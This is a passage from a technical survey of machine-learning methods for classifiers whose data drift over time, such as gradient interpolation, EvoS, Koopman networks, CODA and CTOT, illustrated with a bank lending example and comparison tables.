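The borrower's score illustrates one such step. Let c = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, with squared error as the loss. The example is from year 2, and its correct score is 0.7. The ordinary loss is zero. With δ = 0.5, the straight line starts from t = 1.5, where F is 0.65 and its slope is −0.1. The line predicts 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 for year 2, a squared error of 0.01. Gradient ascent then raises δ to 1, so the line starts from t = 1, where F is 0.8 and its slope is −0.5. It predicts 0.3, a squared error of 0.16. The combined loss is 0 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08.

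For this function, the combined loss at δ = 1 is 0.5c², so its gradient with respect to c is c, or 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step reduces c from 0.4 to 0.2. The fit in years 1 and 2 is still perfect, but the forecast for year 3 drops from 1.4 to 1.0. Further steps bring the forecast closer to 0.6.

With a negative offset of δ = −1 and the original c, the line starts from year 3, for which there are no data. F is 1.4 there and the slope is 1.1, so the line gives 0.3 for year 2, and the error is again 0.16. In this way, labels from the last training period can influence the network's output after that period.

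The extra term penalises bends rather than slopes, so any straight line that fits the data has zero loss. A simpler penalty on the slope would push the model towards not changing at all. On the constructed data set, a slope penalty gave 47.4% accuracy and gradient interpolation gave 70.9%. The higher figure is still well short of 90%, though Nasery and colleagues doubt that much better is possible on average without knowing the future. The preference for straight lines is an assumption about how drift continues.

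### Which parts of the network depend on time

The date enters Nasery and colleagues' network in two places. The first is the input, where an encoding called Time2Vec turns t into eight numbers, some of the form ωt + b and others of the form sin(ωt + b), with trainable ω and b. The second is the activation function. An ordinary ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their version, TReLU, has a threshold g, a slope h and an offset v that all vary with time:

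TReLU(z, t) = z if z ≥ g(t), and h(t)(z − g(t)) + v(t) otherwise

Small networks with one hidden layer of eight units compute these quantities. Nasery and colleagues calculate that this adds 128 + 16d parameters to a layer of width d. For a layer of 100 units, that is 1,728 parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the layer's weight matrix.

The weight matrices are the same at every date, which may leave too little room for change when the whole relationship between inputs and labels is drifting. In principle, a large enough network that takes time as an input can approximate any smooth change, but it may need more units and more data than one whose weights change over time. Nasery and colleagues' results give this concern some support. Performance improved with each additional layer whose activation functions they made time-dependent, although the first layer alone gave a clear gain.

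Their other comparisons separate the effect of the network from the effect of the loss. The first four columns are error rates in percent, and the last two, for retail sales, are mean absolute errors.

| Method | Half-moons | Digits | Electricity | Shuttle | Hobby sales | Household sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no time | 22.4 | 18.6 | 23.0 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Time-dependent network, ordinary loss | 4.1 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
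| Same, with slope penalty | 11.2 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 2.57 |
| Same, with shifted dates | 3.3 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the half-moons, digits and electricity data, most of the improvement comes from making the network depend on time. On the half-moons, this lowers the error from 22.4% to 4.1% with the ordinary loss. Adding the extra term lowers it to 3.5%, but that further drop is smaller than the variation between runs. Networks therefore often learn a reasonable curve even though the ordinary loss doesn't require one. On the sales data, however, the time-dependent network did worse than the one without time until Nasery and colleagues added the extra term.

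The "shifted dates" method trains the network to give the same label when the date is slightly wrong. It assumes slow change and no trend, yet it roughly matches gradient interpolation on three of the six tasks. Searching for the worst offset seems to matter little. With offsets chosen at random, the errors were 3.8% on half-moons and 8.0% on digits, which differ from the results with the search by no more than the variation between runs.

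Gradient interpolation wasn't the most accurate method on every dataset. On online news, its error was 34.9%, against 33.8% for pooled training. On electricity, a method designed to remove all information about the date from the network's internal features had a lower error, 14.1%. On the rotated digits, gradient interpolation's advantage over two other methods was largest when there were only a few past periods to learn from.

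### Adjusting the inputs instead

A developer can also keep the classifier fixed and adjust its inputs as their meaning changes. After years of inflation, an income of 62,500 may put an applicant in the same position as 50,000 once did. If later incomes are multiplied by 0.8, the original classifier works again.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, let a small network choose such corrections. It takes the time embedding from their earlier study, written ψ(t), and produces three numbers for each input x_i: a scale γ_i, a shift β_i and a shape κ_i. The corrected input is

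x̃_i = γ_i · YJ(x_i; κ_i) + β_i

YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which for x ≥ 0 is ((x + 1)^κ − 1)/κ and has a mirrored form for negative numbers. Setting κ = 1 leaves x unchanged. Setting κ = 0.5 turns 3 into 2 and 8 into 4, which shortens a long tail of high values. Cai and Ye chose these three corrections because changes in the mean, spread and skewness of the inputs described most of the drift they saw in the TabReD data sets.

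The corrections can apply to a network's internal values and output as well as its raw inputs. In a plain network, correcting all three improved results on TabReD by 2.09% on average, while correcting only the raw inputs improved them by 1.83%. Two thirds of the 2.09% gain came from one data set, house prices, where the error fell by 11%. The average improvement on the other seven data sets was about 0.8%. For TabM, a stronger model, the improvement was about 0.6%.

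With the corrections, TabM had the best average rank in the comparison, at 3.5. CatBoost, a set of decision trees with no special treatment of time, came next at 4.4. The bank might still prefer trees, because on the loan default data XGBoost had an AUC of 0.864 and the corrected TabM had 0.846.

Cai and Ye train the corrections with the ordinary prediction loss, so after the last training date the loss constrains them no more than it constrains a plain network with a date input. Their form does limit them, because three numbers per input leave much less room for an erratic curve than a whole network does.

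### Learning about drift from artificial data

All these methods build an assumption about drift into the loss or the network. Another approach is to train a model on many artificial data sets that drift, so that it learns how drift usually continues.

It builds on TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole labelled training set as its input, along with the new cases, and predicts their labels in one pass without any change to its parameters. Its developers train it once, on millions of artificial data sets. If φ stands for a process that could have generated the data D, the trained model approximates

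p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The model averages the predictions of all the processes in its training, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. In ordinary TabPFN, each process stays the same for the whole data set, so its predictions don't account for drift.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, changed the artificial data. They generated each data set as follows:

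1. Draw a random *structural causal model*, a network in which each variable depends on its parent variables and some noise.
2. Choose a few of its connections to change over time.
3. Draw a second random causal model that takes the time as its input and produces the strengths of those connections.
4. For each period, set the strengths and generate examples. Use some of the variables as inputs and another as the label.
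5. Show the transformer the labelled examples from earlier periods, with their dates, and train it to predict the labels in later ones.

In one such data set, a variable that acts like income might affect the label less each period. Because the inputs, the label and the changing connections are placed at random, the data include covariate, label and conditional shift. Helli and colleagues trained the model on about 30 million data sets, which took roughly a week on eight graphics processors. The trained model then took an average of 11 seconds per task, with no settings to tune.

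The tests used 8 synthetic and 10 real data sets, with both held-out examples from the training periods and examples from later periods. The table shows F1 scores for the later periods.

| Model | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, last period only | 0.574 | 0.637 |
| TabPFN, all periods, no date | 0.467 | 0.668 |
| TabPFN, all periods, with date | 0.567 | 0.661 |
| CatBoost, all periods, with date | 0.588 | 0.646 |
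| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.697 | 0.682 |

On the synthetic data, giving ordinary TabPFN the date helped a lot, and training on drifting data helped even more. On the real data, the date made almost no difference, and the drift-trained model had only a small lead, with an AUC of 0.822 against 0.820 for the best alternative and accuracy of 73.6% against 71.2%. Helli and colleagues suggest that real shifts are smaller, more complex and harder to extrapolate than those in their synthetic data. The clearest benefit on real data was in calibration, where the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.083 to 0.062.

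Two of the ten real data sets don't involve drift over time. One, on heart disease, uses age groups as its "periods", so the model learns from younger patients and predicts for older ones. The other, on house prices, uses the years the houses were built. The real data sets are also small because TabPFN could not handle large ones at the time, and Helli and colleagues cut several down to about 1,300 examples.

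They compared the model with gradient interpolation only on the rotating half-moons, where the model was 98.0% accurate and gradient interpolation was 96.5% accurate. They left gradient interpolation out of the main comparison because it cannot extrapolate far ahead, so it remains unclear which does better on real data.

In a less favourable and more recent test, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), Drift-Resilient TabPFN was used on 14 data sets with various kinds of shift, and accuracy on the shifted data was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. But only one data set involves a shift over time, in a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Most of the others involve a change of hospital, population or image style, which the model's training did not cover. The result shows that training on drift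 doesn't protect against shifts in general, and it provides little evidence about drift over time.

The artificial data could also be more realistic. *CaDrift* (2026) notes that examples in Helli and colleagues' generator do not depend on earlier examples, and presents a generator in which they do.

### Foundation models on later data

Newer tabular foundation models do fairly well on later data even without a special method for drift. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight conventional models on 142 data sets. It did not test Drift-Resilient TabPFN. On the data sets with a temporal split, the foundation models ranked below tuned conventional models.

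Data set size explains most of this. Of the temporal data sets, 57% have more than 100,000 training examples, compared with 8% of the rest, and the foundation models do badly on large data sets of any kind. In a regression that accounted for size, a temporal split had no significant effect on the best foundation model's rank. The only two properties with a significant effect were having more than 100,000 examples and having to predict for new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data.

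This evidence is limited. The percentages imply that only nine or ten of the temporal data sets have 100,000 examples or fewer, so the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compares the models' ranks rather than their accuracy, so even if drift doesn't hurt foundation models much more than it hurts decision trees, both could still get worse. Some of the researchers helped develop the foundation models TabPFN or TabICL, or the conventional model RealMLP, so as a group they had an interest in both sides of the comparison.

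With a foundation model, the choice of which past data to train on becomes a choice of which examples to put in the input. A common method is to retrieve the past cases most similar to the new one. *TabDivER* (2026) warns that under drift these may be out of date, because a borrower who looks like today's applicant may have applied when the same income indicated a different risk. On six TabReD data sets, retrieving a more varied set of examples helped TabPFN-v2, which can take only a small number of them. It made TabICL worse, because that model can take a much larger random sample, which already covers the past well.

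## Modelling how features and data move

Cai and Ye learn how to correct a classifier's inputs by minimising the prediction loss. A developer can instead measure how the data moved in the past and forecast where they will be next. In a neural network, developers usually measure *features*, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the inputs and that the final layer turns into a prediction. Some methods look for features that have not drifted. Others forecast how the features will move, or generate an artificial data set for the coming period.

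### Features whose link to the label has not changed

Suppose the link between income and default has changed every year, but spending a given share of income on repayments has always indicated the same risk. A classifier that used only this share would not have gone out of date, and the bank might hope it won't in future. *Invariant learning* searches for such features automatically.

One well-known version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features φ(x) on which a single final classifier w is the best choice in every domain:

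minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), where w must also be the best classifier on φ within each domain e

Here R_e is the average loss in domain e. Income would fail this test, because the best rule for income differs between year 1 and year 5. CORAL is a simpler method that compares domains without using the labels. It adds a penalty to the loss when the covariances of the features differ between domains.

Both methods need the data divided into domains. Yao and colleagues create these by sliding a window of L periods along the T training periods, which gives T − L + 1 overlapping windows. With seven years and a window of three, the domains are years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. The penalties do not depend on the order of the windows, so they don't use the direction in which the data are moving.

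When change is predictable, a method that ignores its direction loses useful information. In the earlier example of the turning boundary, a point's label depends on its angle, and the link between angle and label changes every period. IRM would have to discard the angle, leaving no useful information, even though the boundary turns by exactly 18 degrees each period.

*LingSante-Pulse* (2026), a paper on models of physiological signals, has a short proof that puts a number on this cost. Suppose training pushes the features of two cases to within ε of a common point. The features are then at most 2ε apart, and a linear final layer whose weights have length at most L gives outputs at most 2Lε apart. If the correct answers differ by Δ, the mean squared error on the two cases is at least

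¼ · max(0, Δ − 2Lε)²

A bank could include the price level as an input so that its network can distinguish a borrower in year 1 from one with the same income in year 5. If their default risks are 20% and 60%, but invariant training makes their features identical (ε = 0), the network can do no better than predict 40% for both, and its error is at least ¼ × 0.4² = 0.04.

The other weakness is that a link may fail in the next period even if it held in every past one. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), which deals with networks whose connections change over time, uses a mask to divide each node's features into a stable part and a changing part. The method explicitly assumes that a stable part exists and is good enough for prediction. Past data can refute this assumption but can't show that it will hold in the future. For example,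 the repayment share might indicate the same risk for ten years, until the bankruptcy law changes.

Test results for invariant learning are mostly poor. *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared IRM and CORAL with pooled training on five data sets. On the Yearbook portraits, IRM averaged 94.5% accuracy on future periods and CORAL 91.8%, against 88.5% for pooled training. On the other four, both did worse than pooled training. IRM's accuracy was lower by 7.1 points on rotated digits, 6.5 on arXiv papers, 4.8 on satellite images and 1.2 on news headlines. Yao and colleagues also found that most invariant methods had no clear advantage over pooled training.

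### A fixed code and two moving ones

A model can keep the stable features and also learn how the rest change. Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, did this with a method called LSSAE. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short random code and learns by reconstructing the input from that code. LSSAE has three codes:

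- a static code z^c, which represents what stays the same, such as which digit an image shows;
- a moving code z^w_t for the inputs, such as the angle of the digits in period t;
- a moving code z^v_t for the labels in period t.

LSSAE reconstructs an input from the static code z^c and the input-drift code z^w_t, and predicts its label from z^c and the label code z^v_t. Two recurrent networks, one for each moving code, learn to predict that code from its earlier values. To classify a future case, LSSAE computes z^c from the input, forecasts z^v_t and combines the two. The prediction doesn't use z^w_t directly, but z^w_t captures the drift in the inputs so that z^c can stay free of it.

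Qin and colleagues trained on the first half of the periods, chose settings on the next sixth and tested on the last third. On five data sets where mainly the inputs drift, LSSAE averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for pooled training. More than half of that gain came from one synthetic data set, Circle, where the points move steadily around an arc. On three data sets where the labelling rule also changes, LSSAE averaged 58.9% and pooled training averaged 55.5%. LSSAE scored slightly below pooled training (60.8% against 61.5%) on one of these three, Sine-C, where the labels suddenly reverse. Qin and colleagues suggest that LSSAE cannot handle an abrupt change because there is no continuous pattern to learn.

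### EvoS: forecasting the mean and spread of each feature

Xie and colleagues' own method, EvoS, forecasts two numbers for each feature, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. It then standardises the features of the new period with these forecasts:

z = (f − μ̂) / σ̂

The final classifier uses z, so it receives features with roughly the same mean and spread in every period. EvoS forecasts the logarithm of σ, which guarantees that σ̂ is positive.

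Suppose a bank's data has a single feature, income in thousands. Each year its mean has risen by 4 and its standard deviation by 10%, and EvoS has learned both trends.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Logarithm of standard deviation | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Standardised value of an income of 45 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.53 |

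If the classifier predicts default whenever z is below −0.5, the forecast raises the income needed to pass in year 4 to about 45,300, whereas year 3's statistics would leave it at about 42,000. An applicant who earns 45,000 passes in year 1, but in year 4 would fail with the forecast and pass with year 3's statistics.

EvoS is designed for developers who can't keep their old data. At each period t, the developer has the labelled examples from that period and the stored means and standard deviations from earlier ones. Training goes as follows:

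1. An attention module, which weighs the entries of a sequence against one another, predicts the statistics of period t from the stored ones. Separate modules look at windows of one, two and three periods, and EvoS averages their predictions.
2. The network standardises the features of period t with the predicted statistics and learns to classify the results.
3. The attention modules learn to make the standardised features have mean 0 and variance 1.
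4. EvoS stores the predicted statistics, and the developer can discard the data.

EvoS uses an additional loss to keep the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features, from fitting only the current period. It draws artificial features from the stored distributions of past periods. A second network is trained to distinguish these from current features, and the encoder is trained to make them hard to distinguish. This loss discourages any change in the features between periods, so EvoS is partly an invariant method.

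EvoS produces an encoder, a classifier and a forecast of the statistics for each future period. To forecast several periods ahead, it uses its own earlier forecasts as if they were past data, so errors can accumulate.

The table shows average accuracy over the future periods, of which there were between three and seven, depending on the data set.

| Data set | Pooled | Incremental fine-tuning | EvoS |
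|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 88.5 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Rotated digits | 92.1 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| Satellite images | 59.8 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| News headlines | 71.5 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| arXiv papers | 52.4 | 52.4 | 53.2 |

Incremental fine-tuning is the fairer comparison because, like EvoS, it trains on only one period at a time. EvoS beats it on all five data sets, but by no more than about one point. On the satellite images, pooled training beats EvoS by five points. Xie and colleagues suspect that these images don't drift much over time, in which case more data would help more than a forecast.

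It is also unclear how much of the small gain comes from forecasting. On Yearbook, EvoS without the adversarial loss scored 94.3%, slightly below incremental fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues' ablation study includes eight variants, but none standardises with the last period's statistics instead of the forecast ones. That comparison would have measured the value of the forecast directly.

EvoS relies on the link between a standardised feature and the label staying the same. This is reasonable under inflation, where an applicant's income relative to other applicants may matter more than the amount. But mean income would also rise if the bank opened a branch in a wealthy district. An income of 45,000 would then indicate the same risk as before, and EvoS would wrongly start to reject applicants who earn that much. The means and standard deviations could be identical in both situations.

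### Temporal Koopman Networks: a linear step in learned coordinates

A mean and a standard deviation describe only part of how features move, and the movement can follow a complicated rule. In 1931, the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that one can describe nonlinear change with a linear rule by tracking suitable extra quantities.

Take a system with two numbers, a and b, that change at each step according to

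a → 2a, and b → b + a²

The square makes this rule nonlinear. Now track a third number, c = a². It goes to (2a)² = 4c, so the rule becomes

a → 2a, b → b + c, and c → 4c

which is linear in a, b and c. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the three numbers go from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 4) and then to (4, 5, 16). Multiplying by the same matrix gives every step.

In general, if the state v changes by v_{t+1} = F(v_t), and g computes the new coordinates, the *Koopman operator* K is the linear map that satisfies

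K g(v_t) = g(F(v_t)) = g(v_{t+1})

Most systems need infinitely many coordinates for this to hold exactly, but a neural network can learn a finite number for which it holds approximately. *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a classifier's features, while Yu and colleagues forecast the classifier's parameters.

Zeng and colleagues' Temporal Koopman Networks (TKNets) learn an encoder, a set of coordinate functions and a matrix K. The training data are labelled examples from a sequence of periods, and each training step uses two consecutive ones:

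1. Take an equal number of examples of each class from period i, compute their coordinates and multiply them by K.
2. Average the results within each class. These averages are forecasts of where the centres of the classes will be in period i + 1.
3. Compute the coordinates of examples from period i + 1, without multiplying by K.
4. Assign each of these examples to classes according to its squared distance from the forecast centres, and adjust all three components to make the correct class more likely.

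To classify future data, TKNets apply K to the labelled examples from the last period and assign each new case to the class whose forecast centre is nearest.

TKNets track each class separately, so they can follow the turning boundary, which EvoS can't. The centres of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary and turn with it by 18 degrees per period. A rotation is a linear map, so K can be a rotation by 18 degrees, and the forecast boundary for the sixth period is then exactly right. EvoS would apply the same rule in every period, because the points are always evenly spread around the circle and so, for any given encoder, the mean and spread of every feature stay the same.

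Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why they match the features within each class. In simplified form, it is

future error ≤ error on the forecast data + G [ √(D/2) + √(λ/2) ]

G is the range of the loss. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and real features within each class over past steps, and the training loss is designed to reduce it. λ measures how consistently the data evolve. For the best single K, it limits how much forecast quality can differ between any two periods, including the future one. If D and λ are both 0.02 and G is 1, the error on the real future can exceed the error on the forecast by at most 0.2.

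A longer history does not reduce the λ term. A developer can't calculate λ in advance, since it depends on the period to be predicted. If the movement changes speed or direction, λ is large and the bound guarantees little. The bound also has no term for changes in how common each class is, and TKNets' predictions don't account for class frequencies.

The table shows accuracy on the next period for six data sets. In EvolCircle the inputs move along an arc, and in RPlate the boundary rotates 12 degrees each period while the inputs do not move.

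| Data set | Pooled | Last-domain | Gradient interpolation | TKNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolCircle | 72.7 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| RPlate | 63.9 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Rotated digits | 79.4 | 70.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| School portraits | 95.8 | 80.9 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Tree cover | 71.8 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| Satellite images | 54.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

TKNets are the most accurate on all six datasets, but their lead over gradient interpolation is small. Zeng and colleagues report averages of 85.7% and 83.3%, a lead of 2.4 points. However, gradient interpolation's six results average 84.2%, which cuts the lead to about 1.5 points. The "periods" in the tree-cover data are distances from water, so that result doesn't measure change over time.

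TKNets seem to have removed only a small part of the boundary's lag on RPlate, even though a perfect forecast is possible on this task. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, a boundary that lags by 12 degrees misclassifies about 6.7% of them. Last-domain training misclassified 5.9% and TKNets 5.0%.

TKNets do better on rotated digits when the history is long or the drift is fast. With 7 periods, TKNets scored 81.1% and pooled training 81.3%, but with 19 the scores were 86.3% and 74.4%. TKNets led by 2.5 points when the digits turned by 3 degrees per period, and by 31 points at 20 degrees. When predicting four periods ahead, TKNets were still 72.2% accurate, while gradient interpolation had fallen to 41.1%, about the same as pooled training. This agrees with Nasery and colleagues' view that gradient interpolation, their straight-line method, suits only the near future.

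### SYNC: separating causes from coincidences

A feature can change predictably over time and still be the wrong one for a classifier to rely on. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic camera that took most of its pictures with vehicles in the daytime and most of those without vehicles in the evening or at night. LSSAE learned to rely partly on the light, so it tends to detect a vehicle in any daytime picture.

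He and colleagues' method, SYNC, builds on LSSAE. It assumes that each input comes from static and moving factors, and that only some factors of each type cause the label. The shape of a car would be a static cause, and the light a moving factor that causes nothing. A third element, the drift factor, represents changes in how the causes affect the label. From a sequence of labelled periods, SYNC learns as follows:

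1. Compute a static and a moving code for each input, and train a recurrent network to predict the moving code from its past.
2. Add a penalty for *mutual information* between the two codes, so that they don't store the same thing twice.
3. Select part of the static code with a mask. Train the selected features to be similar for examples of the same class in consecutive periods, and different for examples of different classes.
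4. Select part of the moving code in the same way, using the selected static features of the same period as the reference.
5. Learn the drift factor from the sequence of labels, and classify from the selected features and the drift factor together.

He and colleagues prove that this gives the best causal predictor for each period, provided that the causes resemble one another more than the coincidental features do among examples of one class. They consider this condition easy to satisfy, but their own example raises a doubt. If nearly all the pictures with cars show daylight in every period, the daylight may vary less between pictures than the cars do. SYNC could then select the daylight as a cause.

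SYNC was tested on seven data sets, split into training, validation and test periods in the same proportions as in Qin and colleagues' study. In an ablation on rotated digits, the basic model with moving codes averaged 44.1% on future periods, and the mutual-information penalty raised this to 45.7%. Adding only the static causes gave 48.7%, adding only the moving ones gave 49.2%, and adding both gave 50.8%. In the worst future period, the static causes helped more than the moving ones (44.1% against 42.9%), perhaps because stable features limit the damage when a forecast is wrong.

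### CODA: generating data from forecast correlations

The methods above all forecast something inside a particular network. Another approach is to generate a data set for the coming period and train an ordinary model on it.

In *CODA*, Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict the next period's examples directly with a recurrent network. This worked badly on the electricity data, partly because the network matched the distribution of each variable separately and lost the relationships between them. Comparing full joint distributions on a grid would take too much computation, because a grid with k points for each of n variables has kⁿ points. With 10 points for each of 20 variables, the grid would have 10²⁰ points.

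CODA forecasts a much smaller object, the matrix of correlations between variables. With 20 variables, there are only 190 different pairs. The input is a sequence of labelled tables, one per period, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate a correlation matrix C_t for each past period.
2. Train a recurrent network to predict each matrix from the earlier ones, and use it to forecast the next one, Ĉ_{T+1}.
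3. Train a generator on the last period's data, with a penalty for any difference between the correlations in its output and the forecast ones.
4. Generate a labelled data set for period T + 1, and train a classifier on it.

The generator thus starts from the most recent data and changes the relationships between variables to follow the trend. An ablation gives more direct evidence that forecasting helps than anything in the EvoS study. Removing the forecast matrix raised the error from 2.3% to 15.6% on the half-moons and from 10.3% to 26.5% on electricity. The higher errors are close to those from last-domain training (14.9% and 25.8%), as one would expect from a generator that only imitates the last period.

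Correlations leave out a lot of information about the data. If every income rises by 10%, the correlation between income and anything else stays the same, so CODA's forecast would not include the rise. Chang and colleagues prove that similar distributions have similar correlation matrices, but very different distributions can also have the same correlations. Their bound also gets looser in proportion to the number of variables, and they conclude that data with many variables are hard to generate this way.

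### CTOT: following individual examples

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *Temporal Domain Generalization via Learning Instance-level Evolving Patterns* that summary statistics lose information about individual cases near the decision boundary. Their method, CTOT, forecasts where each example would move. Because no example appears in more than one period, CTOT pairs each one with a plausible successor.

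To find the pairs, it uses *optimal transport*, which is a way of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If c_ij is the cost of moving example i to example j, the method chooses shares γ_ij ≥ 0 that minimise

Σ_ij γ_ij c_ij

under the condition that every example in both periods is fully used. The cost is the squared distance between the examples' features plus a penalty for different labels.

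Suppose three borrowers who defaulted in year 1 had incomes of 10, 20 and 30 thousand, and three who defaulted in year 2 had incomes of 18, 28 and 38 thousand. Optimal transport pairs 10 with 18, 20 with 28 and 30 with 38. Income rises by 8 thousand in each pair, so the forecast for year 3 is 26, 36 and 46 thousand. Pairing each borrower with the nearest one in year 2 would match both 10 and 20 with 18, and 30 with 28. The average income would then appear to rise by only 1.3 thousand.

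The full method takes labelled examples from each past period and has five steps:

1. Train an encoder on all the periods together, with a separate final layer for each period, and then fix it.
2. Pair the examples in each period with those in the next, and join the pairs into paths.
3. Fit a *neural differential equation* to the paths of each class. This is a network that gives the direction and speed of movement at every point, so the periods needn't be evenly spaced. An extra loss keeps the movement smooth between periods.
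4. Continue the paths to the future date to get artificial examples.
5. Estimate the distribution of the artificial examples in each class, forecast how common each class will be, and combine the two with Bayes' rule to classify new cases.

In an ablation with the half-moons, optimal transport gave an error of 1.5%, random pairing 7.1% and nearest-example pairing 25.3%. Random pairing probably beats nearest-example pairing because it gets the average movement right, even though the individual paths are wrong. On the electricity data, optimal transport gave an error of 10.6%, and both alternatives gave 18% to 19%.

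The method can go wrong when cases appear or disappear instead of moving. Suppose all defaulters in year 1 earn about 20,000, but half of those in year 2 are a new group who earn 60,000. Optimal transport has to use every example, so it creates paths from 20,000 to 60,000, and extending these would predict defaulters who earn 100,000. CTOT also depends on an encoder that it fixes before it models any drift. If future cases differ in some way that the encoder ignores, the paths can't capture that difference.

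### Training any kind of model

CODA's output is an ordinary labelled table, so a developer can train any model on it. This matters for decision trees, which often do well on tabular data but have no smooth parameters for a method like gradient interpolation to adjust. Chang and colleagues used CODA with a plain neural network, a transformer and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. CTOT is less flexible because its artificial examples consist of features from its own encoder, but any classifier that accepts those features could use them.

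The table compares errors on the period right after the training data. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is a mean absolute error. The CTOT column is for the version with random noise in its differential equation.

| Task | Pooled | Last-domain | CODA, neural network | CODA, LightGBM | CTOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 22.4 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Electricity | 23.0 | 25.8 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
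| Online news | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 33.3 |
| Appliances | 10.2 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Both methods do much better than the baselines on three of the four tasks. On the online news task, where drift is weak, every kind of model does worse when trained on CODA's data than with pooled training. A better model can't recover information that the generator has lost, and LightGBM does worse than the plain network. Each result comes from a single test period.

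*Seq2Synth* (2026), a benchmark for generators of sequential tabular data, includes a test in which models learn from earlier observations and predict later ones. The generators preserved broad signals useful for classification more reliably than the finer changes over time needed for forecasting. In a related test that did not split the data by time, no generator was consistently the best.

### Several of the methods on the same data

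The comparison by He and colleagues includes many of these methods, all with the same encoder and classifier architecture. The experimenters built drift into three of the seven data sets (Circle, Sine and the rotated digits). The other four (school portraits, traffic-camera pictures, power supply and online news) contain natural data. The averages below are given separately for the two groups.

| Method | Built-in drift (3 data sets) | Natural data (4 data sets) |
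|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 52.2 | 72.8 |
| IRM | 51.2 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| LSSAE | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| CTOT | 62.4 | 72.5 |
| SYNC | 70.5 | 75.1 |

SYNC beats pooled training by 18 points on data with built-in drift and by about 2 points on natural data. Its lead is 0.7 points on power supply, and it is slightly behind on online news. CTOT, which did well one period ahead, has no advantage on natural data here. The test periods make up the last third of each data set, so most are several steps ahead, and small errors in a path can grow. Most results for pooled training, IRM, CORAL and LSSAE match those of Qin and colleagues to the decimal, so He and colleagues probably reused them. IRM's accuracy on the traffic-camera pictures looks like a copying error. It is 60.6% here but 64.1% in the earlier study, where 60.6% is IRM's average over five data sets. With 64.1%, IRM's average on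 natural data would be 71.2%, still below pooled training.

### What each method keeps fixed

The methods differ in what they need to stay the same.

| Method | What may move | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Everything except the chosen features' link to the label | The best classifier on those features |
| EvoS | The mean and spread of each feature | The link between standardised features and the label |
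| TKNets | The centre of each class | The linear step from one period to the next |
| SYNC | Some of the causes, and their effect on the label | Which features are causes, and the pattern of movement |
| CODA | Correlations between variables | The trend in the correlations, and most other properties of the latest data |
| CTOT | Individual examples | The encoder, and the smooth movement within each class |

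A developer can test several of these assumptions on past data. EvoS, TKNets and CODA forecast measurable quantities, so the developer can hold out the latest period, forecast its means, class centres or correlations, and compare them with the real ones. For EvoS, this check doesn't need labels. In the income example, the developer would use the first two years to forecast a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 12.1 for year 3. If the real mean were 43, the trend would have failed, and the previous year's statistics would have been the better guess. But an accurate forecast of income would not show whether inflation or a new branch had raised it, so the bank would still have to wait for some of the new loans to be repaid or to default.

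## Forecasting the model's parameters

EvoS, TKNets, CODA and CTOT all forecast something about the data and derive a classifier from it. A developer can also forecast the classifier's weights directly. She fits a set of weights to each past period, treats the sets as a time series and predicts the next set. Researchers call this series a *parameter trajectory*. The bank's weights on income of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 formed a trajectory with a single parameter, which extrapolated to 0.6.

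Kumagai and Iwata forecast the parameters of logistic regression classifiers this way in 2016. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, and networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The weights of networks trained separately on each period may therefore not change smoothly from one period to the next. The neural methods train the past classifiers and the forecasting rule together, which helps keep these changes smooth.

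### When a forecast beats the latest weights

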